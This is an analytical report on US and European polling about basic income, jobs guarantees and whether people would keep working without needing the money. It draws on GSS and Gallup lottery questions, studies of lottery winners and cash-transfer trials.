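ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) dismisses the Blue Rose report as "a Democratic Party messaging document". The Blue Rose report does end by comparing how much different videos increase support for Democrats, which is a good reason to be wary of its questions about corporations and billionaires. It is a weaker reason to doubt the result on jobs and cash, because voters on both sides gave the same answer.

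Blue Rose also asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world in which robots and AI do almost all paid work. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that they preferred a jobs guarantee, under which government provides work for anyone who needs it, to a basic income. Middle-aged people were more evenly split, and consistent Democratic voters leaned towards a basic income. It's unclear what the guaranteed jobs would be in such a world, and respondents may have imagined very different kinds of work.

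Cash payments do better in some polls. In June 2026, Verasight asked 1,000 adults to select as many as they liked from a list of seven ideas (*Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, 2026). The most popular was a tax on AI companies and data centres to fund a dividend for all Americans, chosen by 39.9%. Free retraining was close behind at 37.3%, and the difference is well within the margin of error.

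The word "dividend" may have helped, because it presents the money as a share of profits instead of a substitute for wages. When the Blue Rose poll that Ramamurti describes asked who should own robots and AI, the most common answer was that every citizen should own an equal share. The dividend option also named someone else who would pay, but it did not specify an amount, and a dividend could be much smaller than a basic income. Jerusalem Demsas, the founder of The Argument, raised the same problem with her magazine's poll, in which voters supported both a jobs guarantee and a basic income if AI causes the problems people fear. She noted that the answer depends on whether people imagine $15,000 or $50,000.

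### Whether wanting to work explains the opposition

A basic income usually gets less support than training or job creation, but majorities support it in some polls, particularly when the question mentions automation or a tax on AI companies. These results only partly support the claim by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, that basic income polls badly, which he attributed in August 2026 to people wanting to work.

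Ramamurti's article contains the best evidence for Ball's explanation. Most respondents agreed that jobs provide dignity and purpose. Even among young people and non-voters, who were the most open to a world without paid work, fewer than 30% thought it would be good to be free to pursue their own interests instead.

But low support for a basic income would not by itself show that people oppose it for this reason, since recipients could keep their jobs. Ball's explanation also fits poorly with Pew's 2020 survey, in which opposition was strongest among people aged 65 and over, at 72%, most of whom have already retired.

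Some opponents of a basic income may care more about whether other people work than about working themselves. The European Social Survey asked what should happen to the benefits of an unemployed person who turns down a job because it pays much less than their last one. About 74% said the person should lose at least a small part of their benefits. Someone with that view could object to unconditional payments without strongly wanting to work themselves.

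Cost is another possible reason, since most Americans who supported a basic income in Gallup's 2017 poll were unwilling to pay higher taxes for it. Immigration may also be a reason. Parolin and Siöland found that Europeans who wanted to restrict immigrants' access to benefits were less likely to favour a basic income, especially in countries with high social spending.

A pollster could test Ball's claim by asking the same people whether they would keep working if they didn't need the money and whether they favour a basic income. If he is right, those who would keep working should be more opposed to a basic income than people of the same age, income and party who would stop.

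## Would people keep working if they did not need the money?

In 1955 the American researchers Nancy Morse and Robert Weiss asked employed men whether they would keep working if they inherited enough money to live on comfortably, and about 80% said they would. *How many Americans would keep working after winning the lottery?*, which summarises later research by Scott Highhouse, Michael Zickar and Maya Yankelevich, reports that the share had fallen to about 72% by around 1980. They found that it kept falling gradually until 1994 and then levelled off at about two-thirds.

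The yearly figures do not show a steady loss of interest in work. The longest series comes from the General Social Survey (GSS), which NORC at the University of Chicago has run since 1972. It asks people whether they would keep working if they had enough money to live "as comfortably as you would like" for the rest of their lives. The percentages below are calculated from the yearly counts for the GSS variable *richwork*. They are unweighted and exclude "don't know" answers.

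| Year | Would continue to work (%) | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 69 | 819 |
| 1974 | 65 | 821 |
| 1980 | 77 | 877 |
| 1994 | 66 | 1,360 |
| 2008 | 72 | 874 |
| 2018 | 72 | 1,003 |
| 2021 | 62 | 1,624 |
| 2022 | 65 | 1,452 |
| 2024 | 65 | 1,333 |

From 1973 to 2018, the share of GSS respondents who said they would continue working moved between 65% and 77% without a lasting trend. It was lower in 2018 than in 1980 but higher than in 1974. Morse and Weiss's 1955 figure is not directly comparable because they interviewed only men, while the GSS also interviews women, who have been less likely to say they would continue.

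The share was lower in all three surveys after 2018. Between 2018 and 2024 it fell from 72.1% to 65.4%, or 6.7 points. The margin of error for the difference combines the variances of the two samples:

1.96 × √(0.721 × 0.279 / 1,003 + 0.654 × 0.346 / 1,333) = 0.038, or 3.8 points.

The fall is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, although the true margin of error is somewhat wider because the GSS does not use a simple random sample.

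A change in how the GSS collects answers might explain why fewer people say they would keep working. Interviewers used to visit most respondents at home, but the GSS moved most of its 2021 survey online during the pandemic and has used a mixture of methods since. A code for people who skipped the question on the web first appears in the 2021 counts. People may find it easier to admit to wanting to stop when there is no interviewer to impress. The people who agree to take part may also be different. The disappearance of "don't know" from the 2021 results can't be the reason, since only 6 people gave that answer in 2018.

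The share fell by 10 points in the year the survey switched from face-to-face to web interviews, and recovered slightly when face-to-face interviews resumed, so the switch may explain the fall. Attitudes may also have changed during the pandemic, when many people lost their jobs or began to work from home. Comparing web and face-to-face respondents from the same year would help to separate the two explanations. Until someone does that, the fall is weak evidence that Americans have become less attached to work.

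### Gallup's $10 million question

In a series of polls, Gallup has asked workers whether they would continue to work or stop if they won $10 million in the lottery. In the first, reported in Moore (1997), *One Of Four Workers Would Fire The Boss*, those who would continue then said whether they would keep their current job or take a different one. The table compares that poll with those reported in Lyons, *$10 Million Question*, and Gallup (2013). The 2004 and 2013 figures for keeping the same job or taking a different one are approximate, because Gallup published them as shares or ratios of those who would continue.

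| Year | Workers interviewed | Continue (%) | Same job (%) | Different job (%) | Stop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 616 | 59 | 35 | 23 | 40 |
| 2004 | 580 | 55 | 36 | 19 | 44 |
| 2013 | 1,039 | 68 | 45 | 23 | 31 |

Even in 2013, fewer than half of workers wanted to keep the job they had if they did not need the money. The 68% who wanted to keep working included people who would rather do something else.

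In 2004, 59% of workers under 50 said they would keep working, compared with 45% of those aged 50 and over. In 2013, older workers were again more likely to say they would stop. The older workers who would continue mostly wanted to stay in their current job, while the younger ones were more divided between their current job and a new one. In 2004, men were more likely than women to say they would continue (61% versus 48%). Lyons suggests that women may feel more torn between work and family.

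How people feel about their job has a large effect on whether they would keep it, but a much smaller one on whether they would work at all. Gallup classifies workers as engaged if they are involved in and enthusiastic about their work. In Gallup's *"Engaged" Workers Would Keep Jobs Upon Winning Lottery*, nearly two-thirds of engaged workers would have kept their current job after winning the lottery, compared with 42% of those who were not engaged and 20% of the "actively disengaged". BenefitsPRO (2013) reported a much narrower range for the shares who would work somewhere, at 75%, 67% and 61%, so most actively disengaged workers apparently objected to their current job rather than to working in general.

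Gallup offered several explanations for the rise between 2004 and 2013. Workers might have valued their jobs more after the 2008 recession, or found more identity and satisfaction in them. Ten million dollars might also have seemed less valuable because of inflation and greater awareness of how heavily jackpots are taxed. Gallup ruled out an ageing workforce as the cause, since older workers are the most likely to stop working.

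The GSS results make the explanation about money more plausible than the one about the recession. If the recession had made people value work more, the GSS figure should have risen too, but it was 70% in 2004, 2010 and 2012. A fall in the perceived value of $10 million would affect only Gallup's poll, because the GSS doesn't name a sum. This explanation isn't fully convincing either, as American consumer prices rose by only about a fifth between 2005 and 2013, and $10 million was still far more than most workers earn in a lifetime. Gallup also interviewed at least half of its 2013 sample by mobile phone, which was unusual in 2004, and this may have changed who answered.

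Less than a year later, a poll by the recruitment company CareerBuilder produced a much lower figure. BenefitsPRO's *All employees dream of hitting it big in the lottery* (2014) reports that 51% of workers said they would work even if they didn't need to financially, and 30% said they would keep their current job. The trade publication PLANSPONSOR reports a sample of 3,372 workers, who answered online. Gallup's respondents spoke to an interviewer, so the 17-point gap is another hint that people are more willing to say they would quit when they don't have to say it to someone, although the questions and samples also differed.

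### Reasons for staying, and work centrality

CareerBuilder asked people who would keep working after winning the lottery why they would stay. The most common reasons were that they would be bored without work (77%) and that work gave them a sense of purpose and accomplishment (76%). Financial security beyond the winnings was a reason for 42%, so some respondents had not accepted the premise that they no longer needed the money. Only 23% said they would miss their co-workers.

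Psychologists call the general importance of work in someone's life "work centrality". They measure it by asking people how important work is to them, or whether they agree with statements such as "Life is worth living only when people get absorbed in work." It differs from job satisfaction, because a person can care a great deal about working but dislike their current job.

In the early 1980s, an international team compared work centrality across countries in the Meaning of Working project. Arvey, Harpaz and Liao reproduce some of the results in *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners*. The share of people who rated the importance of work at 5 or more out of 7 was 81% in the United States, 74% in Japan, 69% in Israel, 66% in Belgium, 64% in Germany and 58% in the United Kingdom. In seven countries, people with higher work centrality were more likely to say they would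 keep working after a lottery win, but the relationship was modest. The country figures are therefore only a rough guide to how each population would answer the lottery question, and they are more than forty years old.

### What lottery winners do

Arvey and colleagues wrote to lottery winners in Ohio and Iowa to test whether people keep working after a win, and analysed answers from 117 who had not already retired. Of these, 14.5% had stopped working, 63% had stayed full time with the same employer, 14% had continued part time, and 10% had started a business.

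The prizes ranged from $23,000 to $31.8 million before tax, and many were too small to retire on. Winners who kept working received $2.59 million on average. The average for the whole sample was $3.63 million, so those who quit must have received nearly $10 million on average, about the sum in Gallup's question. How much winners cared about work made little difference among those with small prizes, who mostly had to keep working anyway. Among winners of large prizes, the people who cared most about work were the least likely to quit. A 64-year-old bus driver who won $20 million wrote that the money would not affect his work habits.

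However, the researchers measured work centrality after the win, in some cases 12 years later, so some winners may have come to see work as less important only after quitting. The response rate is a bigger problem, because only 16% of the winners who received the questionnaire returned it. If 40% of those who didn't reply had quit, the share of all recipients who quit would be about 36%. Arvey and colleagues found no significant difference in prize size between the respondents they could identify and the other winners, which is reassuring, but they could not check whether those other winners were still working.

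Earlier studies by the sociologist H. Roy Kaplan gave very different answers. Arvey and colleagues report that Kaplan found in 1978 that nearly 80% of people who won $1 million had quit, compared with about 25% of those who won $50,000. Another study, from 1985, found that only 11% of winners had quit. A million dollars in the 1970s was worth roughly $2.5 million to $4 million in 1999 prices, close to the average prize in Ohio and Iowa. The size of the prize therefore doesn't explain why so many more of Kaplan's millionaires left their jobs. Because the results vary so much, we can't tell from surveys of winners what share of people would quit.

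Tax records avoid the bias that arises when only some people answer a survey. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) used them to follow American lottery winners from 1999 to 2016, comparing each household's earnings before and after the win. For every extra $100,000 of wealth, annual household earnings fell by about $2,300. The fall was larger for households that had been in the top quarter of incomes ($3,100) than for those in the bottom quarter ($1,300).

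Golosov and colleagues also worked out how much of the prize each household had available per year. For each extra dollar of this unearned income, earnings fell by about 50 cents. The household paid about 10 cents less tax as a result, so its take-home pay fell by 40 cents. Winners therefore used 40 cents of each dollar to replace pay they gave up by working less, and had 60 cents left for extra spending.

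The effect was much smaller in Sweden. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, compared people who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. They estimated that each dollar of unearned income reduced lifetime earnings by about 11 cents. Over the first ten years, a $100,000 prize reduced the winner's earnings by about $800 a year, and the couple's combined earnings by about $1,000. That is less than half the American figure. Golosov and colleagues found that European estimates remain smaller even when the methods match, and warn against applying one country's results to another.

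These results are compatible with most winners staying in work, because people can work less without stopping. If ten winners each earned $50,000, and one quit, three cut their week from five days to three and six carried on as before, nine would still be working but their combined earnings would fall by $110,000, or 22%. Cesarini and colleagues found that shorter hours accounted for most of the fall in winners' earnings in Sweden, and that winners were no more likely than others to change employer or occupation.

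The lottery question offers only two answers, continuing to work or stopping, so it can't show who would rather work less. In *Sustainable Working Life in Intensive Care*, which asked older nurses the question in interviews, one nurse wanted to work less but not to stop, because she enjoyed the job and the people she met. Gallup's poll would have counted her as someone who would continue.

### Plans for life on a basic income

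Winning $10 million is very different from receiving $1,000 a month, so pollsters have also asked people what they would do with a basic income. In several European polls from around the time of the Swiss referendum, very few people said they would stop working.

In December 2015 the Swiss polling company DemoSCOPE interviewed 1,076 people, of whom 676 had jobs. *Omnibus Suisse 2015* (2016) reports that 2% of those with jobs said they would definitely stop working if they received a basic income, 8% said they would probably stop, and 69% said they would definitely not. In households with incomes below 5,000 francs a month, 16% said they would probably stop, but only 41 people with jobs were in that group.

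In April 2016, the Berlin company Dalia Research asked 10,000 people across the European Union about a basic income that would cover all basic needs and replace other social security payments. BIEN (2016) reported that 4% said they would stop working and 7% said they would work less, while 34% expected no effect on their work choices. When Dalia repeated the survey in March 2017, 37% expected no effect.

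Dalia let respondents choose only one answer, although several overlap. Someone who chose "spend more time with family" might also plan to work fewer hours. BIEN (2017) therefore warned against concluding from the second survey that only 11% would stop or cut back. The problem seems serious, because when DemoSCOPE asked Swiss respondents about family time as a separate yes-or-no question, 53% said they would spend more time with their families, compared with 15% who picked that option in Dalia's 2016 survey. Some of this time would probably come out of working hours.

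People tend to think others are much more likely than they are to stop working. In the Swiss poll, about a third of respondents thought that other people would stop (BIEN, 2016). The gap was wider in Germany, where YouGov surveyed 2,033 adults in May 2016 for Mein Grundeinkommen, a group that campaigns for a basic income. In that survey, 8% said they would stop working and 82% said they would continue, but half believed that most people would stop.

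These beliefs can't all be right, because if most Germans would stop working, a large share of the 82% were wrong about themselves. People may overstate their own commitment to work because it sounds respectable, or underestimate everyone else's because they picture an idle stranger instead of a colleague. The two questions also weren't equivalent, since one was about the respondent's plans and the other about "most people". For a fairer comparison, a pollster could ask respondents to guess what percentage of workers would quit, then check the average guess against the percentage who say they would quit themselves.

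Cash trials provide some evidence of whether people would keep working. In the largest recent American one, the research organisation OpenResearch paid 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Results published in 2024 showed that recipients were 2 percentage points less likely than the comparison group to be working or looking for work, and worked about 1.3 hours a week less. In a German trial, recipients worked 39 hours a week, also about an hour less than people without the payment, according to Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen's *People work better when they're not driven by fear*.

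These results are much closer to what people predict of themselves than to what they predict of others. But the payments were temporary, and few people would give up a career for an income that ends after three years. The results also depend on the size of the payment and who receives it. The MIT Press Reader's *The Fatal Trap UBI Boosters Keep Falling Into* points out that people who worked little beforehand and receive small grants usually work more during a trial, as happened in Stockton, California. Such a result is weak evidence of how full-time workers would respond to a larger, permanent payment.

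### If most people had stopped working

The lottery question assumes that the winner's job still exists and that nearly everyone else still works. The answers might change if most other people had stopped. A winner who quits today may be bored partly because friends are at work all day, and may lose standing because people still judge one another by their jobs. If few people had jobs, there would be more company during the week and less shame in not having one. On the other hand, a whole society might find it harder than a single winner to fill the time, as most Americans expected in Pew's 2017 survey. Lottery winners and cash trials can't show which effect would be stronger, because the people around the recipient keep working.
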